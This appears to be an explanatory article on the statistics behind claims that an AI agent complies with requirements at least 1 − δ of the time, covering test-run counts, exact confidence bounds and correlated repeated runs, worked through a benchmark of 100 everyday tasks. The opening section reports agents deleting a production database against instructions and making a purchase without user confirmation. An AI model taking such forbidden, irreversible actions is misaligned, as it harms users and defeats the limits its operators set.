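# Probabilistic reliability claims for AI agents: what P(compliant) ≥ 1 − δ requires in practice

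## What the claim says and how test runs support it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. The model receives a task, outputs a request for an action (such as opening a file, querying a database or sending a message), and receives the result. It repeats this until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. The software that passes the requests and results back and forth is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold.

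A probabilistic reliability claim has the form P(compliant) ≥ 1 − δ. It means that an AI agent given a task from a stated source will meet every requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. A run is one complete attempt at one task, and the failure rate is the probability that a run is not compliant. The claim allows a failure rate of at most δ, so δ = 1% means at most one non-compliant run in a hundred over the long term.

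Part of the interest in such claims comes from agents that did well in tests and then badly in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated both agents as capable. The paper also reports tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, in which reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases while accuracy rose much faster.

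### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it normally picks each token at random from a list of candidates, weighted by their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, its output can vary between runs. Computers round their arithmetic, the rounding depends on how a busy server groups and splits its work, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal candidates is chosen. Tools add more variation, for instance through timeouts. Agents amplify these differences because one different token can mean a different command, which returns different text, which the model then reads before its next step.

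*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs with automated tests to check each fix. The study ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The usual headline score is pass@1, the share of single runs that pass. The gap in pass@1 between the best and worst of ten identical repeats was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One model at temperature 0 scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

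*WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, provides unplanned evidence on the same point. Two of its configurations differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first-attempt results should have matched. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one configuration and failed in the other. With another model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did. None of the models in these two studies is near the current frontier, and stronger models may well be more consistent, but the sources of randomness are the same.

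Two other scores recur in this literature. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. For the strongest model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, pass@1 was 63.5%, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%. Pass@k suits work where someone can discard bad attempts. It is a poor guide to an agent that sends emails or deletes records, because those actions take effect on the first attempt.

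The task is also random, since nobody knows which request will come next. The failure rate averages over both the draw of the task and the agent's own randomness, so it doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. A failure rate of 1% may mean that every task goes wrong one time in a hundred, or that one task in a hundred goes wrong every time. P(compliant) is 99% in both cases, but in the second, a user whose daily work is the failing task would see the agent fail every time.

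### What the claim has to name

"This agent is 99% reliable" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the agent version, the harness, the task distribution, the requirement, the scorer, δ and α. Suppose version 3 of an online shop's refund agent runs in the shop's own harness on requests drawn at random from September's tickets. The claim is that in at least 99% of runs, the agent issues no refund outside the written policy and reveals no other customer's data, as judged by two trained reviewers. Here δ is 1%, and α, the error probability of the test behind the claim, is 5% (explained below).

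*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reduces the list to a failure definition, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and evidence for the exact configuration in use. Results from Bjarnason and colleagues support the requirement for exact configuration. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another. A second model fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when only the temperature changed. The testing system matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "evaluation harness" for the system that supplies the task, starts the agent, runs the checks and produces the score. This is easy to confuse with the harness through which the agent acts.

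Most of the judgement goes into defining the requirement. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by unsound reasoning, and would count a run as a success if the agent recognised that it could not handle the case and passed it to a human. Many people would score those runs the other way. An agent can also satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. For example, a refund agent that turns down every request never breaks the refund policy. So a claim about prohibitions needs either a requirement that the agent complete the task or a separate figure for how often it does.

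Rabanser and colleagues' compliance measure comes close to an estimate of P(compliant). They write a set of constraints, such as no exposure of personal data and no destructive operations, have an AI model check each task for violations, and report the share of tasks without any. They score severity separately, and they keep safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average score. Reporting only δ has the same problem, because a minor slip and a deleted database each count as one failure unless the requirement covers only serious violations.

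The best available advice on the scorer comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything, and to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. Agent evaluations are formally outside the document's scope, but the Network notes that many of the practices also apply to them.

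### δ describes the agent, α describes the test

The refund claim contains two percentages. The first, δ = 1%, limits the agent's failure rate, so the claim is still true if around 100 out of 10,000 requests go wrong. The second, α = 5%, limits the chance that the test produces a false bound. Any finite test can do this, because an agent that fails in 2% of runs will sometimes complete a whole batch without a failure. A valid procedure keeps the chance of a false bound at or below 5%, whatever the agent's true failure rate. The confidence level is 1 − α, here 95%.

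Making α smaller reduces the tester's chance of wrongly accepting the reliability claim, but it doesn't make the agent fail its customers less often. Swapping the values of α and δ changes the number of runs required. A claim with δ = 1% and α = 5% takes 299 runs without a failure, while one with δ = 5% and α = 1% takes 90.

Learning theory uses these letters differently. A typical theorem there holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" over the draw of the data, and ε is the tolerated error. That δ corresponds to α in the refund claim, and that ε corresponds to the refund claim's δ. The δ in a paper's "with probability 1 − δ" may therefore be the chance that the paper's guarantee is wrong, which readers can determine by checking what is random in the sentence.

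### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the runs are independent and each fails with probability p. Then n runs all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who intends to announce "the failure rate is at most δ" after n clean runs makes a false announcement only if p is really above δ, and in that case the chance of n clean runs is below (1 − δ)^n. To keep the error probability within α, the tester needs

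(1 − δ)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − δ), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ).

For δ = 1% and α = 5%, that is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs. (With 298, the error probability is 5.004%.) The table gives the number of runs needed in the usual cases, when one failure is allowed, and when α is stricter.

| δ | Clean runs, α = 5% | Runs with one failure allowed, α = 5% | Clean runs, α = 1% |
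|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |

For small δ, the α = 5% column is close to 3/δ, so after n runs with no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Lowering α from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more runs. Each extra nine in the reliability figure takes ten times as many, which is why rare harms are so hard to rule out by testing.

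The rule protects against false assurance, but good agents often fail it. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the rate a 1% claim allows, gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% fails about one test in four. A failed test therefore shows only that these runs don't support the claim, not that the claim is false.

### The exact bound when some runs fail

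Once failures turn up, the tester needs a more general formula. Clopper and Pearson published it in 1934. Suppose x of n runs fail. The upper bound is the failure rate p at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = α,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. Any higher failure rate would make so good a result less likely than α, and the tester rules it out on that ground. With x = 0 the sum has a single term, and the equation turns back into the zero-failure rule.

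With one failure in 299 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from just under 1% to 1.58%. A bound below 1% requires 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail. These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% is assigned to the risk that the bound is too low, the only error that matters to someone relying on the claim. Statistics packages usually report a two-sided interval, which assigns 2.5% to each end. The upper end of that interval falls below 1% only after 368 runs without a failure, so a published "95% interval" differs from a "95% upper bound" even if the method has the same name.

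The tester also has to set the number of permitted failures in advance. A test that requires 299 clean runs and a test that allows one failure in 473 runs each pass an agent at the 1% limit just under 5% of the time. If the tester starts with the first test and extends it to the second after one failure, that agent passes 7.6% of the time. If a team repeats the 299-run test up to ten times and reports the first clean batch, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 40%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against the same habit in benchmark work, where people look at several runs and then publish the best one.

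Other methods give other answers from the same data.

Wilson's score interval, from 1927, is a normal approximation that computes the spread at each candidate failure rate instead of at the observed one. After n clean runs, its one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is z² / (n + z²) with z = 1.645, which drops below 1% at 268 runs. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of runs would produce 268 clean runs in a row 6.8% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow, so the Wilson bound is slightly too low here.

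A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. With a uniform prior, x failures and s successes give a Beta(1 + x, 1 + s) distribution for the failure rate, and 298 clean runs put 95% of that distribution below 1%. Unlike a confidence bound, the result is a direct statement about this agent ("given the prior, the failure rate is below 1% with probability 95%"). It also depends on the prior. With another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, about 190 clean runs are enough, and an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would complete that many without a failure about 15% of the time. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, point out that results from an older version of a model can serve as the prior for a newer one. Their purpose is to rank models, and for that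 this looks like a sensible way to save computing time. In a reliability claim, it would bring in evidence from a system that is no longer running, which a sceptical customer would probably question first.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1. The true failure rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/α) / 2n), again with error probability α. This bound is loose near zero because it ignores the low variance of rare events. With 299 clean runs the bound is 7.1%, and a 1% bound requires 14,979 clean runs. The inequality is more useful for partial-credit scores, where the exact binomial formula doesn't apply.

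### Why the textbook error bar fails here

Most error bars on AI benchmarks come from the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of runs. If every run passes or every run fails, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width. An agent with no failures therefore gets a failure rate of 0% ± 0% whether it was run three times or three thousand times.

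This is normal for a reliable agent. An agent with a 1% failure rate gets through 100 runs without a failure 37% of the time, and each time the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which excludes the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time here.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to check the method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, generated 80,000 small test sets, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. Nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Few of the simulated rates were near 100%, the range that matters for reliability claims, so this average may understate the shortfall there.

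*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) looked more closely at pass rates near 0% and 100%. The paper introduces evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI tests, and its simulations used twelve pass rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten points of 0% or 100%. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate. The bootstrap resamples the observed results, so when they all agree its interval shrinks to a single point, as it does with the normal approximation.

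| Method | Average | Worst case | At 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% |

At 100 runs, the normal approximation's coverage was still only 91.3%. Its overall coverage improved to 90.6% on samples from real benchmark results, where the Wilson interval's coverage was 95.8%.

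Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both recommend Wilson for a single pass rate, and the former call Clopper-Pearson overly conservative because its intervals are wider than they need to be. For estimating a score or comparing models that seems right. A reliability claim has lopsided stakes, though. A bound that is too high costs the developer some extra runs, and one that is too low tells a customer that an unsafe agent is safe. Clopper-Pearson is the only method in the table that never fell below its advertised 95%, and it does so by construction, so it is the better default for P(compliant) ≥ 1 − δ. (Both simulations concern two-sided intervals. They don't separate the misses that would hurt a customer from the harmless ones.)

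### These tasks, similar tasks, or tasks in use

Even when the formula is correct, the result may not apply to the tickets the shop cares about. If the shop tests its refund agent on 300 tickets from September, the result might be about those 300 tickets, September's tickets in general, or whatever customers write in December.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, names two of these. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimates of the two can be almost the same, but their uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the uncertainty comes only from variation in the model's behavior between attempts, and enough repetition can make it as small as needed. The interval for generalized accuracy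 is wider because it also accounts for the chance selection of test questions. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model was better on the test, but the data did not establish whether it was better on questions of that kind.

How much the distinction matters depends on how much results vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST compares two tasks from a reasoning benchmark on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One asks about simple tables, the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question and varied more from question to question. On the arguments, they were less consistent on a given question and varied less from question to question. Repeating the same questions would therefore make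 the estimate more precise for the arguments than for the tables, while adding new questions would help more with the tables.

Statistical methods also differ in whether they measure reliability on a fixed set of tasks or across the population the tasks came from, though this is often left unstated. The Bayesian scheme of Hariri and colleagues estimates an average over a fixed set of questions from repeated trials. The zero-failure rule and the Clopper-Pearson bound apply to the population when each run uses a freshly drawn task. If a team repeats one small task set many times and plugs the total number of runs into the zero-failure rule, the resulting bound will appear to cover the population when it does not.

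No formula can establish the agent's reliability on December's deployment tasks from September's tickets alone. Someone has to argue that the tests resemble actual use, a property evaluators call external validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for test conditions that match real use as far as is practical, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. α doesn't cover this part of a reliability claim, which rests on knowledge of the customers and the product.

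### What has to be true for the bound to hold

Inferring "at most 1% failures, with 95% confidence" from 299 clean runs relies on six assumptions. The calculation gives the same result even if one of them is false.

1. The runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task share that task's difficulty, so 299 of them carry less information about other tasks than 299 different tasks would. Related tasks cause the same trouble. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, as in a reading test with several questions per passage, the ordinary intervals fell short on small samples, and so did the standard correction for grouping.

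2. The tasks are a random sample from the distribution that the claim names. Tasks that an engineer found interesting, or that were easy to automate, come from some other distribution which nobody has written down.

3. The scorer is right. If it overlooks half of all violations, a bound of 1% on the failures it reports is a bound of 2% on the failures that happen.

4. The tester fixed the rule before seeing any results. That covers the number of runs, the number of permitted failures, the definition of a failure and the treatment of runs that crashed.

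5. The system stays the same. Pan and colleagues want a retest of whatever is affected each time a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer apply. For an agent on a hosted model that the provider updates every few weeks, a certificate could expire before the shop has finished reading it.

6. The inputs stay the same. Any difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution is a distribution shift. It can come from a new season or a new group of customers, or from a person who studies the agent and writes the one request that breaks it.

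## A benchmark of 100 everyday tasks: why 53,100 runs are not 53,100 independent trials

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants on everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant for four people or answering a clinic about an appointment. In November 2026, the team ran 12 models in five harnesses on the same 100 tasks. In each harness, a model made three attempts at every task at each of three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before it acts. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, which leaves 59 configurations (model and harness pairs) and 53,100 runs.

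The zero-failure rule requires only 299 runs when δ is 1%, but they must be independent. ShellBench's 53,100 runs are not all independent, because each of its 100 tasks accounts for 531 of them.

### What counts as a pass

A ShellBench task has a short request (median 43 words) and a simulated workspace with a median of 188 files. These include emails, calendar exports, receipts and saved web pages, and some are out of date. In one task, the user wants a single restaurant for dinner that evening. A saved web page lists a bistro as open, but the bistro has since emailed to say it is closed for a private party.

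For 90 of the tasks, an AI judge checks each run against a list of criteria, and the other ten tasks have their own code tests. Of the 721 criteria, 340 concern correctness and 381 concern safety. Under the safety criteria, for example, the agent must not quote a private family note or choose a restaurant that conflicts with a guest's allergy. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

This all-or-nothing grading suits a claim of the form P(compliant) ≥ 1 − δ, which counts each run as either compliant or not, but it makes the score very sensitive to the list of criteria. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue but only 152 passed, because 331 failed solely for not naming the files behind the decision. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information from the whole benchmark, the score of the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, rose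 from 62.5% to 74.7%. The second score is probably more relevant to a user who only wants a restaurant table.

The table gives the results for the four leading models and for the weakest one, averaged over harnesses and effort levels.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Runs that failed a safety criterion | Estimated cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
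| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% | $0.01 |

Over all 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed a safety criterion. In 2,589 of those 8,340 runs the agent had met every correctness criterion, so a user who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong. Not all of these failures are harmful acts, though. In the 20 tasks that Koc and colleagues marked for release, the safety criterion that failed most often required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup failed it. (The judge also makes mistakes: it agreed with human graders on 90% of 278 sampled criteria.)

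### Three scores for one agent

ShellBench reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3, which can each be estimated from repeated runs. If c of n runs of a task pass, the usual estimate of pass@k for that task is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where the fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run failed. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, credits this estimate to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every run passed. With four passes in five runs, the estimate is 100% for pass@3 and 40% for pass^3. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

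ShellBench has three attempts per task, so its pass@3 is the share of tasks with at least one pass, and its pass^3 is the share with three passes. No formula can extend pass@k to values of k much larger than the number of runs. A task that failed all three attempts might still pass once in a hundred, and Ye shows that in this situation the data support only a lower bound.

GPT-6 Astra has a success rate of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, pass@3 would be 95% and pass^3 would be 0.625³, or 24%. The actual figures are much closer together because the three attempts usually had the same result. All three passed in about 49% of cases and all three failed in 25%. Only 26% of cases were mixed, compared with the 70% expected if every task had the same success rate.

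Someone who gives Astra the same errand three times has a 49% chance of three successes, but someone who gives it three different errands, each drawn at random from the same source, has only a 24% chance. Pass^3 is a stricter test than pass@1, but it still overstates how reliably Astra would complete a day of varied work.

### How much 300 runs are worth

The three scores are enough to estimate how much the tasks differ. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a randomly chosen task. Then pass@1 is the average of p, written E[p], and pass^3 is E[p³]. Pass@3 is 1 − E[(1 − p)³], which multiplies out to 3E[p] − 3E[p²] + E[p³]. Solving for the unknown term gives

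E[p²] = (3 × 0.625 + 0.488 − 0.751) / 3 = 0.537.

The variance of p between tasks is E[p²] − E[p]², or 0.537 − 0.391 = 0.147 (calculated from unrounded values). The result of a single run on a random task has a total variance of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The difference, 0.088, is the variance between runs of the same task.

The intraclass correlation, usually written ICC or ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. Here it is 0.147 / 0.234, or about 0.63. It would be 0 if all tasks were equally hard for the agent, and 1 if each task always gave the same result. When Astra attempts the same task a second time, it passes 86% of the time if it passed the first time and 23% of the time if it failed.

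The ICC, ρ, determines the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance of the score compared with the same number of independent runs. With R runs per task, the design effect is 1 + (R − 1)ρ. For three runs it is about 2.25, so 300 runs on 100 tasks give as much information about other tasks as about 133 independent runs. More repeats soon add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is about 160.

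These numbers are approximate because the published scores pool five harnesses and three effort levels. Astra's averages in the five harnesses ranged from 55.4% to 65.3%, but differences of that size add only about 0.001 to the variance of 0.147. Pooling matters more for the limit of 160, which applies to one harness at one effort level. An average over all fifteen combinations could carry somewhat more information, because some tasks may be hard only in certain harnesses.

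Two other results in the paper support the calculation. Koc and colleagues scored the first, second and third attempts separately in each harness. With a run-to-run variance of 0.088, the three scores, each covering 300 runs, should have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The typical standard deviation for Astra was also 1.7 points.

The other result is that Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion 11.1 points more often than Astra, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1. Koc and colleagues computed that interval by resampling whole tasks, which keeps all runs of a task together. If each model's 4,500 runs were independent, the interval would extend about 1.5 points either way and be less than a third as wide.

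### The same 100 tasks, or new ones

For a claim about these 100 tasks alone, which NIST would call benchmark accuracy, only the noise between repeated runs matters. The table below uses the variances for Astra to compare that with a claim about new tasks. (The margins use the normal approximation, which is adequate for a score near 60%.)

| Design | Total runs | Effective sample size for new tasks | 95% margin for new tasks | 95% margin for these tasks |
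|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 100 | ±9.5 points | ±5.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 runs each | 300 | 133 | ±8.2 | ±3.4 |
| 100 tasks, 9 runs each | 900 | 150 | ±7.8 | ±1.9 |
| 100 tasks, 100 runs each | 10,000 | 159 | ±7.5 | ±0.6 |
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | 300 | 300 | ±5.5 | ±3.4 |

A tester who pools the 300 runs of the second design and treats them as independent gets a margin of ±5.5 points, which is too narrow for a claim about new tasks and too wide for a claim about these 100 tasks.

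Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same double error in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. For the typical model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems tested. The median ICC was 0.74, higher than Astra's, and on average a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of problems. When the intervals allowed for this correlation between runs of the same problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

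Ye illustrates the overly wide interval with an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Every repetition of the benchmark gives exactly 50%, yet the pooled formula still produces a margin of error. According to Ye, the fixed-task question is right for comparing two models on a published benchmark or auditing a closed set of items, and the new-task question is right when the problems represent a larger population. Reliability claims about an agent in use nearly always involve the new-task question.

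It is easy to treat repeated runs as independent trials, even when writing about the problem. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the ICC for agents, but their first formula for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. They ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 86 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. By that formula, the margin on its score of 54.2% would be ±1.3 points. Their results table gives about ±9.3 points, in line with a later formula that separates the two variances.

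If an agent passes all 100 tasks on every attempt, the total variance is zero and the ICC is zero divided by zero, so the tester cannot tell whether the repeats added any information. The cautious course is to count each task once, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Supporting δ = 1% for new tasks would take 299 different tasks with no failures, so even a perfect record on ShellBench would not be enough, however many times each task was repeated.

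### More tasks or more runs

With n tasks and R runs of each, Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the score as

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nR),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task. If the total number of runs nR is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only a larger n reduces the first. A budget of 400 runs should therefore go on as many tasks as possible. In their example, where σ_b² is five times σ_w², using 100 tasks with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

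Zhou and colleagues used this to show that going from one run per task to infinitely many divides the variance by at most 1 + σ_w² / σ_b². The median of this factor across their models was 1.34, which narrows the interval by at most 14%. For Astra on ShellBench the factor is about 1.6, which narrows it by at most 21%, and the three attempts already achieve more than half of that reduction.

This reasoning changes if new tasks are expensive. If writing a task costs c_task and running it once costs c_run, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the best number of runs per task as √(σ_w² c_task / (σ_b² c_run)). With Astra's variances, three runs are optimal when writing a task costs around $17, about 15 times as much as running it once. A ShellBench task has a developer and four human reviewers, so it must cost far more, which supports using more than three runs. But nine runs instead of three would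 narrow the interval for new tasks by only 6%.

Repetition is most useful when the agent is erratic. In Mustahsan and colleagues' data, the older model GPT-4o had an ICC of only 0.30 on GAIA's hardest questions, so most of the variance lay between runs of the same question. Measuring the ICC also requires running each task two or three times, and Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat tasks on their benchmark. Developers can also use repeats to tell whether a failure is a fixed weakness or bad luck, which need different fixes.

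The ICC is less suited to grading the agent itself, a second use that Mustahsan and colleagues propose. They follow a scale from medical research on which an ICC below 0.50 means "poor reliability". An agent that passes every task 99% of the time has an ICC of zero, because no task is harder than another, even though most users would be very satisfied with it. Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low value can come from tasks of similar difficulty. In their tests on FRAMES, a set of questions that require searching several documents, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of eight models and the lowest ICC.

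### The agent is a model in a harness

The choice of harness matters more among the five best models than the overall ShellBench averages suggest. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the harness means lie between 42.9% and 45.2%, and the choice of model explains 95.7% of the variation between configurations. That share is so high partly because the models' scores range from 18.8% to 62.5%. Among the five best models, the choice of model explains 65.6% of the variation and the harness explains 16.5%.

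The difference can be large for a single agent. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of runs in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in one harness and trailed it by 7.6 points in another. These gaps are another reason to specify the harness in a reliability claim.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the same question across 22 agent benchmarks, measuring on a scale from 0 to 1 how far a ranking reflects lasting differences. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, rankings of complete systems (a model with its harness) scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Most of those benchmarks used only two harnesses. If some models suit one harness better than another, adding tasks does not average out that advantage.

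Hardy and colleagues estimated that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Someone ranking models should therefore test them with more harnesses. When evaluating a single deployed system, one can treat its harness as part of the agent. Their main figures are about rankings, but a claim about δ depends on the absolute failure rate, and they found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

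The instructions a user supplies can matter as much as the harness. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks in 432 settings, varying the information it received, its reasoning, its self-checks, its time limit and the size of its model. The information had a larger effect than any other factor, including model size. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same setting. With that much noise, a single run in each of two settings is weak evidence of which is better.

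### Choosing the best of 59

A buyer reading the ShellBench results will naturally look at the top configuration. Selecting a configuration because it scored highest weakens the evidence in the same way as repeating a test until one batch comes out clean.

Suppose 59 configurations each fail in exactly 1% of runs, and each takes the 299-run test on fresh tasks. Each has about a 5% chance of finishing with no failures. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one finishes with no failures is about 95%, so a buyer who quotes only that configuration's result is relying on luck.

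The Bonferroni correction repairs this by dividing α by the number of candidates. With 59 of them, each test gets an error probability of 0.05 / 59, or 0.00085, and the zero-failure rule gives

n ≥ ln(0.00085) / ln(0.99) = 703.8,

so the winner needs 704 clean runs instead of 299. If the buyer also chooses among the three effort levels, there are 177 candidates and the number rises to 814. The correction remains valid when the candidates share tasks, as they do in ShellBench, because it does not assume that their results are independent of each other.

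Separating the choice from the test takes fewer runs. The buyer can pick a favourite on one set of tasks by any method, then run only that configuration on 299 new tasks. The original α of 5% applies again because the buyer is now testing only one candidate.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of this second step from a project that tried to improve a small coding agent for a competition. Three modified versions scored 1.0 to 6.2 points higher than the original in their first trials. Each was then tested on new tasks under a pass rule fixed in advance, and none passed. Two did slightly worse than the original, by 0.35 and 0.39 points, and the third gained 4.1 points but missed the required level of significance.

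Nguyen's data also show why running the original agent more times would not have settled the question. Of 128 tasks, the agent failed 83 in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so only the other 35 could change its score from one run to the next. Its total changed by 1.17 points when Nguyen ran it again, and a developer could easily mistake that stability for a precise estimate of how the agent would perform on new tasks.

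### Where the tasks came from

The analysis so far treats the 100 tasks as a random sample from some larger population. Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 real requests from people who had agreed to share their conversations with AI assistants for research, but they made many choices in getting from those requests to the finished tasks.

A language model turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then grouped the requests into clusters. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters, judged 233 of those clusters coherent, and wrote a description of a typical scenario for each of the 233.

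Developers built a workspace around each scenario they received, with files, emails and simulated applications. The workspace then went through an automated check and a review by two human annotators. Next, the developer wrote the task, and another automated review tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to assess its difficulty and fairness. Finally, two senior reviewers had to accept the task independently. A task rejected more than three times was permanently excluded.

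This is a careful way to write realistic tasks, but it doesn't give each user's request a known chance of selection. People who agree to share their conversations may ask for different things from people who don't, and the project asked them not to disclose private information, which everyday errands often involve. Requests outside the 250 largest clusters had no chance of selection, although unusual requests are a likely source of agent failures. The scenarios also don't reflect how common each kind of request is, so a cluster with a million requests can count for no more than one with ten thousand.

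The difficulty review has the most direct effect on the score. If half of all real requests are so simple that such a review would remove them, and Astra handles all of those correctly, its success rate in use would be 81%, not 62.5%. The benchmark could also overstate the success rate if real workspaces are messier than the simulated ones. Two of the 12 models also took part in the review, so the choice of tasks may have favoured or handicapped them.

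ShellBench can still be used to compare models on demanding errands, but the intervals in this section, including the wide ones, apply only to further tasks made by the same process.

### Variants of one prompt

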